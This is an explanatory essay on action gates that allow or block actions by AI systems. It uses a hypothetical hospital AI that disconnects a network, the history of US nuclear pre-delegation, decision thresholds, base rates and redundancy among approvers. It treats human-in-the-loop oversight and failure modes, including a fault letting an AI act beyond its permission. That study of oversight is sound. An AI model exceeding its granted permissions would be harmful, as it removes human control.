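# Reliability of action and control of action in AI action gates

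## What is an action gate, and how can it fail?

An action gate is the point in a system at which a person, a rule or a machine allows, holds or blocks a proposed action. Examples include the fraud check that can stop a card payment and the exchange of codes required before a missile launch order is carried out. AI systems that act, rather than just answer questions, also need gates for proposed actions such as deleting a file, sending money or shutting down a server.

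A gate can fail by blocking an action that somebody needed or by letting through an action that nobody should have taken. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more common, because extra checks and signatures also hold up some actions that should pass.

Nuclear-armed states have worked on this problem for about seventy years. They wanted weapons that would fire promptly on a proper order, even during an attack, but would not fire because of an accident, a false alarm or a disobedient officer. They tried coded locks, elaborate procedures and, in some cases, giving commanders authority in advance. Their experience is the best available evidence on gates where both kinds of failure could be catastrophic. It is less clear how far this experience applies to AI, because many of an AI system's actions are small, frequent and reversible, unlike a missile launch.

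### A hospital network

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that monitors its computer network and is allowed to disconnect the network from the internet when it detects signs of an intrusion. Hospitals already face this choice. After a cyberattack on the Ascension hospital chain, Fortune (2024) reported that hospital IT officials typically take medical records and appointment systems offline to stop ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) from spreading by itself.

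The signal comes when a server begins sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. In the assessment, the system estimates how likely it is that this is theft rather than, say, a new backup job. Authorisation is the decision to cut the connection, made by whoever or whatever has that right, such as a manager on call or a standing rule that the hospital's management approved months earlier. Execution is cutting the connection. Finally, there may be a chance to stop or undo the action, such as a thirty-second delay in which someone can cancel it or a quick way to reconnect afterwards.

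The gate operates at the authorisation stage, but errors from earlier stages can affect its decision, and assessment is hard. On 26 October 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the University of New Mexico's hospitals. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that three days later the attackers claimed access to 36,000 systems, while officials maintained that the attack had reached only end-user devices and no core servers. Someone who has to decide on a cut-off may have only minutes to assess an attack.

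Disconnecting is also disruptive in itself. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, described phone alerts telling staff to unplug every desktop and take their mobile devices off the Wi-Fi. The hospital diverted ambulances for about two hours and stopped outpatient surgery for the day. The hospital network, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre (equipped for the most severe injuries), also cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026). It is hard to say how much of this disruption came from the intruders and how much from the unplugging.

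The Belgian hospital AZ Monica is a clearer case. It detected anomalies one morning in January 2026 and immediately disconnected all its systems as a precaution, according to ThaiCERT's *AZ Monica Hospital in Belgium Shuts Down Servers Following Cyberattack* (2026). Staff then had no electronic records. The hospital cancelled operations and moved critically ill patients to other hospitals.

### Missed, unauthorised and mistaken actions

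A *missed action* is one that the situation called for and the people in charge had approved or would have approved, but that did not happen. In the hospital example, the ransomware is real, but the manager on call is asleep, and the request waits in a queue while the ransomware locks the files. The hospital loses access to its records anyway, probably for longer than a deliberate shutdown would have lasted. Ascension could give no date for finishing its restoration work.

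An *unauthorised action* happens without valid authority, whether by accident, by malfunction or on purpose. For example, an AI system might have permission to isolate single laptops, but a software fault lets it cut off the whole building. A disgruntled contractor might also send the command. The hospital then faces the same kind of disruption as AZ Monica, although no one with the authority to do so chose it, and must also find out whether it could happen again.

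A *mistaken action* is properly authorized but based on false information or bad judgement. Suppose the strange traffic came from the new backup job, and the manager read the alert, believed it and approved the cut. Ambulances then turn away because of routine maintenance, even though every entry in the log looks correct.

Unauthorised and mistaken actions need largely different remedies, though people often confuse them because both end in an action that should not have happened. Passwords, second signatures and narrow permissions help prevent unauthorised action. To prevent mistaken action, the hospital needs better information, more time or a better decision-maker. Most of the remedies for both failures take time, which leads to more missed actions.

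### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the nuclear version of this problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. His 1992 article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* treated it as the central difficulty in directing nuclear forces. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, wrote that political leaders demanded weapons that would always be available, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody would ever use by accident or without proper authorisation. Many measures that served one demand put the other at risk. Leaders also wanted much stricter civilian control than they had over ordinary weapons, so Feaver and Geers call the problem a trilemma.

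This is official policy as well as theory. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. In practice, "never" means that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the signals that enable and arm the weapon arrive, must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a credible accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million per accident. The department also distinguishes safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as intended, while safety concerns the ways it can fail, so a dud is safe in this sense but unreliable.

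Two pairs of terms describe how states handle the dilemma. *Positive control* covers the measures that ensure weapons can be used when ordered, and *negative control* covers the measures that prevent their use otherwise. Arceneaux (2015) complains in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that writers have given the two terms several meanings. The Department of Defense also uses "positive control" to mean secure custody of a weapon.

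The other pair concerns who holds the ability to act. Top leaders keep it under *assertive control* and pass it to lower commanders under *delegative control*. Arceneaux treats warheads stored apart from their missiles, technical locks and detailed standing procedures as signs of assertive control, and assembled weapons, few locks and freedom to improvise as signs of delegative control. *Pre-delegation* is a delegative measure in which leaders give authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order.

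The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the assertive/delegative split has held the field back. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (2019), he argues that every state eventually cedes the ability to use its nuclear weapons to the people who hold them, so the useful question is when. He guesses that Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime and would give it up early in a crisis. Similarly, a hospital could require an AI system to get approval during office hours and let it act alone at night.

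Feaver also predicted that leaders would delegate control where civil-military relations were stable and keep assertive control where they were volatile. Arceneaux tested this on India and Pakistan and found the reverse. India, with no attempted coup since independence in 1947, had assertive control, while Pakistan, with its long history of military rule, had delegative control. Two countries are a small sample, but the result is real evidence against the prediction. It is not evidence against the dilemma itself, which concerns what leaders want from their weapons and why they cannot fully have it.

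### What a lock does not do

The best-known negative control is the *permissive action link*, or PAL, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. Narang points out that a PAL only delays unauthorised use. It gives no protection against a mistaken order. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the codes are genuine and the lock opens as designed.

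The official definitions have the same boundary. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), "use control" means the measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. The definition does not cover whether the order makes sense. The one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits likewise apply only until the enabling signals arrive. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe deterrence as a security policy with three parts: authorised people can always detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response, they can always launch, and unauthorised people can never launch. An authorised person who launches in response to a threat that isn't there breaks none of these rules, and on a strict reading of always/never, the launch counts as a success for "always".

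So protection against a mistaken order has to come from elsewhere, and there is little of it. Wellerstein (2020) writes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state appears to have the authority to order nuclear use. In the United States, only the President can give the order, and nobody can revoke it once it is given and verified, according to the opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017).

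An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) compares two disasters, one in which an unsure president does not launch although the attack is real, and one in which the president launches although there is no attack. Time pressure makes both more likely, as does the belief that the only choices are to launch at once or do nothing. That belief corresponds to an action gate that can only "allow" or "block", with no option to "hold".

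The hospital's equivalent of a PAL is a secure login for the manager on call. It gives good assurance that the approval came from the manager, but not that the alert was true.

### Where the person stands, and what a breakdown does

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, a network stays up unless a manager approves shutting it down. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop actions already under way. An *autonomous-response system* detects and responds to events without a new human decision each time, so it can have a human on the loop or no human at all.

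According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, Congress required in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that work on AI not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision "requires positive human action". This keeps a person involved in carrying out the decision, but it offers less protection against a mistaken order, since that person may have no better information than the president did.

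Approval takes time, so having a human in the loop makes missed actions more likely. The person can still approve mistaken actions because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. A human on the loop causes less delay but helps only if they notice a mistake soon enough and can still undo the harm.

Feaver and Geers think some automation in network defence is inevitable, since an attack has often done its damage before a commander can collect and weigh the evidence. They also think purely defensive responses should be easy to authorise in advance. The hospital case is a problem for that view, because disconnecting from the internet is clearly defensive and can still send an ambulance to a different city. They argue more convincingly that the dilemma is milder for computer networks than for nuclear weapons, because the effects of cyberattacks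 are often temporary and sometimes quickly reversible. However, even if staff can reconnect a hospital's network in an afternoon, that is too late for a patient who needed surgery that morning.

Gates can also break down, for example when the power fails, the link to the manager drops, or the monitoring software crashes. A *fail-safe* gate is built so that a breakdown leads to no action, and a *fail-deadly* gate is built so that a breakdown leads to action. Narang connects this to who holds control. In an assertive system, nothing can fire without word from the centre, so the system fails safe. In a delegative system, the people holding the weapons can still use them if the leadership is dead or out of contact, so the system fails deadly. A fail-deadly system can still require a human decision. British missile submarines, for example, carry everything their crews need for a launch, but the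 crew would still have to decide. The extreme version is what a War on the Rocks article calls a "dead hand" system, which would ensure a launch even if the political leaders were dead.

In the nuclear setting, inaction is nearly always the better error, but calling it "safe" can be slightly misleading elsewhere. In the hospital, a fail-safe gate leaves the network connected when the monitoring software crashes, which is the wrong result if an intruder caused the crash.

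### Why the evidence is mostly nuclear

AI action gates have been in use for only a few years, but states have been developing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) since the early Cold War. NC3 is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which states direct their nuclear forces. Governments spent heavily on it, argued about it in writing and have since released some of the documents. These include President Eisenhower's top-secret instructions of 1957, which authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for a presidential decision. Further releases since 1998 have supplied some of the missing details.

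Much about how states control their nuclear weapons remains secret. Feaver and Geers call the public record on pre-delegation "murky", and when they wrote, outsiders did not know whether any American pre-delegation was still in force. Narang ranks NC3 among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who had mapped it might be able to disable the whole force. Scholars therefore rely heavily on inference. Feaver deduced his 1992 framework because reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce, and Narang admits that he and others have often inferred a state's control arrangements from its general strategy. This leads to disagreements such as the one over Pakistan, which Arceneaux classes as strongly delegative and Narang sees as keeping tight central control until a crisis begins.

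The record is also lopsided. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are accidents and false alarms to study but almost no evidence about whether the weapons would have fired when ordered. Narang notes that a system meant to work after a nuclear attack can't be fully tested until one happens. Even the false alarms are hard to interpret. A Hudson Institute paper describes the problem with the political scientist Scott Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls": an alarm that ended without a launch might mean that the safeguards caught the error or that everyone was lucky.

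## Why does a stricter gate miss more of the actions it should allow?

A strict gate allows an action only when the evidence for it is strong. Evidence can be weak for actions the gate should allow and strong for actions it should block, so raising the threshold blocks more of both. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to block a good action compared with allowing a bad one. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, expresses that comparison as a number.

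### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that an action is warranted. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the action is not warranted, and *M* the cost of not acting when it is, each measured against the right decision in the same situation. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better bet when

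(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrong action and a missed one are equally bad, the gate should open only when the action is more than 50% likely to be warranted. If a wrong action is 99 times as bad as a missed one, that threshold rises to 99%. The gate then blocks actions that are 98% likely to be warranted, and in 98 of every 100 such cases it blocks an action it should have allowed. The threshold is still correct, because the two wrong actions it prevents would have done more harm than the 98 missed ones.

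Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the harm from a wrong decision need not be financial, and that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine. In his example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Refusing a genuine payment counts as a $20 loss because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one counts as a $20 gain because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least about 85% sure the payment is genuine, but a $10,000 payment only if it is at least about 98% sure. A single gate may therefore need different thresholds for different actions.

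Medicine uses the same formula with different symbols. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic rule, which is to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, corresponding to *M*, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not, corresponding to *F*.

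### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Signal detection theory explains why changing a cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this with a made-up population of patients tested for the eye disease glaucoma by measuring eye pressure. Readings below 10 always mean a healthy eye, readings above 40 always mean disease, and readings in between can mean either. A cut-off of 10 detects virtually every case but also flags many healthy people. A cut-off of 20 detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags half of the healthy. A cut-off of 35 flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of the sick. No cut-off can eliminate both errors as long as the readings of healthy and sick people overlap.

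For an action gate, the cases where the action is warranted correspond to the sick patients in a medical test. A miss means the gate blocked a warranted action, and a false alarm means it allowed an action it should have blocked.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a bowed line called an ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces it to post-war radar research. Making a gate stricter or more lenient only moves it along its curve. Reducing both errors at once requires a better curve, which takes better evidence. Swets and his co-authors describe radiologists in community hospitals who read the same mammograms twice, first in their usual way and months later with a specialist's checklist and a computed probability of cancer. With this help, they became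 as precise as specialists who used the checklist, an improvement that no change of cut-off could have produced.

Waiting can also improve a curve, if new evidence arrives before the delay causes a missed action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes including a waiting time in the response to network alarms, as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless.

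Whether a stricter threshold is worth having also depends on how common the real cases are. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares two thresholds for following up a mammogram. The lenient one catches 95% of cancers and flags 50% of healthy women, while the strict one catches 80% and flags 20%. Suppose 100 women in 10,000 have cancer. The strict threshold then misses 15 more cancers than the lenient one and spares 2,970 healthy women a false alarm, or 198 for each additional cancer missed. If half of the women had cancer, it would spare only two for each additional cancer missed and would look much worse.

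### When real cases are rare

Suppose one case in 10,000 is real, and a detector catches 99% of real cases but also fires on 1% of the rest. In a million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 real ones and fires on 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so fewer than 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) uses the same numbers for a medical test and admits that the answer surprised him too. People tend to hear "99% accurate" and forget how rare the disease is. He then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which two intrusions affect about 20. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but research on power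 stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Operators who stop responding to alarms also fail to act on the real ones.

In the rare case, an alarm is only 1% likely to be real, far below the 0.99 threshold. For a single alarm to justify the action, a detector with the same 99% detection rate would need to fire wrongly about once in a million cases, instead of once in a hundred. The alternative is to require more evidence. If a second detector of the same quality, with entirely separate errors, also fires, the probability rises to about 50%. A third raises it to 98.98%, still just below the threshold. A gate that waits for a fourth would clear the threshold, but all four detectors fire in only about 96% of real cases.

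Rarity changes how much evidence it takes to reach the threshold, but the threshold itself depends only on how bad each kind of error is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who study how far moral values should affect the standard of proof in science, conclude that nobody can set that standard without knowing the base rate, meaning how common the real cases are.

Copying a cut-off from one setting to another is therefore risky. According to Swets and his co-authors, laboratories set the cut-offs for HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and then kept them for diagnosing people. The laboratories used the same cut-offs for low-risk blood donors and visitors at methadone clinics, although the two groups had very different infection rates. In aircraft inspection, missing a cracked wing could kill everyone on board, which is a reason to use a lenient test,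 but cracks are so rare that a lenient test would ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

### Adding approvers

Many gates rely on human approvers rather than a detector. Suppose each approver passes 95% of proper requests and 5% of improper ones, and that approvers make mistakes independently of one another.

| Rule | Proper requests passed | Improper requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 5% |
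| Both of two | 90.25% | 0.25% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Requiring both signatures instead of one cuts improper approvals by a factor of 20 but nearly doubles the share of proper requests that are blocked, from 5% to 9.75%. Accepting either signature does the reverse, so the two rules act as a strict and a lenient threshold on the same two opinions. Whether the second signature is worth requiring again depends on how rare improper requests are. If one request in 10,000 is improper, requiring it blocks about 10,000 extra proper requests for every extra improper one it stops, which is reasonable for missile launches but far too many for office supply orders.

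Requiring approval from two of three people blocks fewer proper requests and allows fewer improper ones than relying on a single approver, because the third opinion adds new evidence. The third person needs to vote only when the first two disagree. The results are exactly the same, and that person reviews just 9.5% of proper requests.

These figures assume that the approvers err independently. Suppose instead that in 2% of improper cases something fools all three together, such as a convincing forged document, and that they otherwise err separately as before. The two-of-three rule then passes 2% plus 0.7% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.7% of improper requests, nearly four times the earlier figure. Adding approvers who fall for the same forgery cannot bring the rate below 2%.

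Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, Jones (2025) estimates that such failures typically make up a tenth of all failures. He finds that where they matter and units seldom fail, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. If shared errors made up a tenth of each approver's 5% error rate, a gate that needs two of three approvals would pass a little over 1% of improper requests.

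Jones recommends parts with different technologies and makers, kept apart and without shared power or controls. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* uses a mathematical model to show that different parts can, in principle, do even better than independent ones. If one approver sometimes misses forged signatures, the other sometimes misses inflated invoices, and they never make the same mistake, then requiring both to sign stops every improper request, even though each alone would pass 5% of them. At the opposite extreme, three managers who sign after reading the same dashboard provide little more evidence than one would.

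### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints at length.

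One problem with redundancy is that an added part can bring down the rest. Sagan illustrates this with a jet in which each engine that fails has a 40% chance of taking out all the others, for instance by catching fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple, an aircraft with one engine loses all power 10% of the time. A second engine lowers this to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5%, which is worse than having only one. The equivalent for a guard force is an extra guard who turns out to be working for the attackers.

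Another is shirking, where people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) suggests that this is partly why more than 100 reviewers missed switches that engineers had apparently installed upside down in NASA's Genesis spacecraft. In the approvals example, requiring two of three people to approve stops more improper requests than one careful approver does only if each of the three lets through less than about 13.5% of them. Above that rate, the organisation would be safer with one approver who knows that nobody else is checking.

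Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people offset a safety gain by taking bigger risks. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Four senior managers at the contractor Thiokol had supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold disabled both seals. Others blame pressure to launch or NASA's habits in judging acceptable risk, but Sagan's interpretation explains why a warning about one seal was not enough to stop the launch.

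Critics accepted that these things can happen but questioned how often they outweigh the benefits. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's results depended heavily on his choice of numbers. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. No public data existed to settle which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run. He also noted that a larger force has enough people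 for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone, and can better survive one traitor.

Reliability engineers objected more strongly. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, calculated how much redundancy is worth having as shared failures become more common and each extra part costs more. They called unqualified criticism of redundancy "misguided" and thought effort would be better spent finding and removing the shared causes. By contrast, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the logic is consistent, but not how much real guards shirk.

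Yellman's distinction between failures that one part induces in another and failures with a common outside cause clears up much of this dispute. A shared outside cause limits how much extra approvers can help, but they still help. With the forged document, requiring two of three approvals lets through 2.7% of improper requests, compared with about 7% for a single approver facing the same forgeries. Redundancy backfires only if the extra part does harm itself, as the burning engine does, or makes the people around it less careful. Sagan showed that this is possible, and his critics are right that it has to be checked case by case.

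### Where the arithmetic stops helping

The formulas require probabilities, and there may be no good ones for rare events. Sagan makes this point about deciding when to stop adding safety devices. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) also record this usage in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. A gate for an event that has never happened has to be set under uncertainty. The one-in-10,000 figure above might really be one in a million, in which case about one alarm in 10,000 would be real instead of one in 100.

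A rough estimate of how bad each error is can still settle some cases. If people agree only that a wrong action is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold lies between 0.909 and 0.999. An action with a 50% chance of being right is then blocked wherever the threshold falls in that range, and people can disagree only about actions whose probability lies within it.

A measured error rate is decent evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks. The 5% error rate in the approvals example is an average over the improper requests that happen to arrive, and someone who wants a bad request approved will choose one that is more likely to get through. Whatever persuades the first approver will probably persuade the second, so their errors are not independent either. Bunn notes that safety engineers protect against random hazards and human error, while security planners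 face intelligent people who may think of an attack that the designers did not. Attackers can also exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites a 1948 warning that guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax about a real one.

Even with perfect probabilities, someone has to choose *F* and *M*. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. They suspect one reason is that the original model left out the patient's own values. In their version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much should want twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment, so two patients with the same test results can rightly choose differently.

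A patient bears the harm from either kind of error, but in the hospital from the previous section, the person whose ambulance goes elsewhere after a needless shutdown is probably not the person whose records leak when a necessary one is missed. No formula determines how to weigh one person's harm against the other's. If a wrong nuclear launch counted as infinitely harmful, the threshold would be 1 and the gate would never open, because no warning is completely certain. Governments that want "always" as well as "never" have therefore implicitly treated that harm as finite, although they don't publish a figure.

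## What did authorising nuclear use in advance gain, and what did it risk?

In July 1948, President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of America's atomic bombs. He told his defence chiefs that they could not treat the bomb like rifles and cannon, according to a diary entry in Burr (2020), *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. In 1956, President Eisenhower gave officers permission to fire some nuclear weapons without asking him first. By 1960, he had extended that permission to strikes on the Soviet Union. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and Johnson publicly denied that it existed.

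Pre-delegation changes who judges whether the evidence justifies a launch, and it lets that person act when nobody above them can answer. It doesn't change how bad a wrong launch or a missed one would be.

### Air defence came first

Advance authority was originally meant for defence against Soviet bombers. In February 1955, a panel led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower on how to meet a surprise attack. The panel wanted defenders to engage bombers as early and as far from their targets as possible, which left little time to call the White House. It recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament for air defence, with "advance authority" to use them instantly. Eisenhower signed that authority in April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*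 (2010), which draws on work by the historian Christopher Bright.

Anti-aircraft weapons of the time had trouble hitting fast, high-flying aircraft, and a nuclear explosion made up for poor aim. By 1961, nuclear anti-aircraft weapons accounted for as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

This part of the policy was not secret. In September 1957, General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the President had already approved the use of any available weapon against a hostile aircraft. He expected to still be on the phone to people "when the thing went off".

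### The orders of 1957 to 1960

In May 1957, Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, which Lay wrote in 1958 as executive secretary of the National Security Council, lists the new circumstances in which commanders could use nuclear weapons: against an attack from the sea, in defence of American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The new authorisation would not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions. Eisenhower approved a first set in January 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960.

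The drafters wanted limits from the start. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks or to defend minor forces. Commanders could use only the size and number of weapons necessary, only against necessary military targets, and had to report to the President immediately. The later instructions kept the distinction between major and minor. Soviet or Chinese forces had to be attacking "major" American forces with the evident aim of making them militarily ineffective (National Security Archive, 2001).

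The advance authorisation could also apply to a conventional attack. Burr (2001) gives an example: if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe would have had authority to use nuclear weapons first.

The orders to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers, survive in a censored copy, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The commander could act on his own authority only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or a successor. He had to ensure he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as he could reach the President or a successor again. Retaliation required the President's order unless an attack had made it impossible for the President and the Defense Department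 to communicate.

The equivalent orders for the Atlantic, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to identify all possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. If he sent bombers to retaliate, he had to warn the crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

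Much of the text is still secret. The State Department's published copy of the nine-page orders for Europe, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, omits four whole pages and the subject line. A declassification panel released a fuller version of the general instructions in 2001, but Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to releasing the rest because some of it related to war plans still in effect. The missing passages could contain loopholes or further safeguards.

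### Why defence had the looser rules

The clearest summary of the conditions is *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, which national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Johnson in September 1964. It describes four situations.

| Situation | Contact with the President | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
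| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the US | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

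Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces. This fits the threshold formula in the previous section, under which a gate should open more readily when a wrong action does less harm relative to a missed one. A small warhead exploding high in the air would kill an aircrew and perhaps nobody on the ground. The Air Force was confident enough of this to have five officers stand in the Nevada desert in July 1957 while a nuclear air-defence rocket exploded 18,000 feet above them. A missed interception could mean the loss of a city, and there would be only minutes to prevent it.

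Retaliation is different on both counts. A mistaken strike on the Soviet Union would have started a nuclear war. Waiting also does less harm if the bombers and missiles can survive, because the attack has already happened and retaliating an hour sooner would not save the people it killed. This second difference was smaller in the 1950s than later, because an attack might have destroyed many of the bombers on their airfields.

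The rule for forces abroad was also meant to keep a war small. According to the National Security Archive, presidents thought a crisis over a place such as Berlin was one of the most likely ways for a war to start, and they did not want a clash there to trigger an automatic attack on Soviet territory. The instructions therefore limited what commanders could do as well as giving them authority, although nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would keep to the same limits.

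One weakness in the case for looser defensive rules is that it is based on single shots, while the United States planned to use thousands of air-defence weapons, spread across the country near the places they protected. Bright suggests that these may have been among the most dangerous nuclear arms, because wide deployment and advance authority together made inadvertent use in a crisis more likely. In January 1963, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, also worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. An air-defence warhead fired by mistake and exploding over the American coast could have caused that confusion.

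### What Kennedy and Johnson did with it

Eisenhower and an aide showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office. Within two weeks, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Burr attributes this to Kennedy's reluctance to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, the general who had commanded the D-Day landings.

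McNamara concluded after Cuba that pre-delegation was not in the American interest and that only the President should decide whether to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. Yet in March 1964, he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's pre-delegation, which Johnson understood to be basically the same. Perhaps McNamara had found no better plan for what should happen if the President was dead.

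The arrangement became an election issue that autumn. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and advised him to admit that instructions existed for some very specialised contingencies, but Johnson did not correct his statement.

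Johnson did change the instructions four years later, when they were code-named "Furtherance". On 14 October 1968, in a meeting mostly about Vietnam, his new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, explained that they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, adds that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Clifford and the others recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Johnson approved the change the next day.

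This is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which did not mention China and said the orders allowed a strike on the Soviet Union only after a nuclear attack on the United States. Either the orders had changed since then, or the summary left out something important. Burr doesn't know exactly which plan Clifford's group had in mind. In either case, even a loyal commander who followed the orders could have destroyed two countries in response to an accident, and the government did not fix this until 1968.

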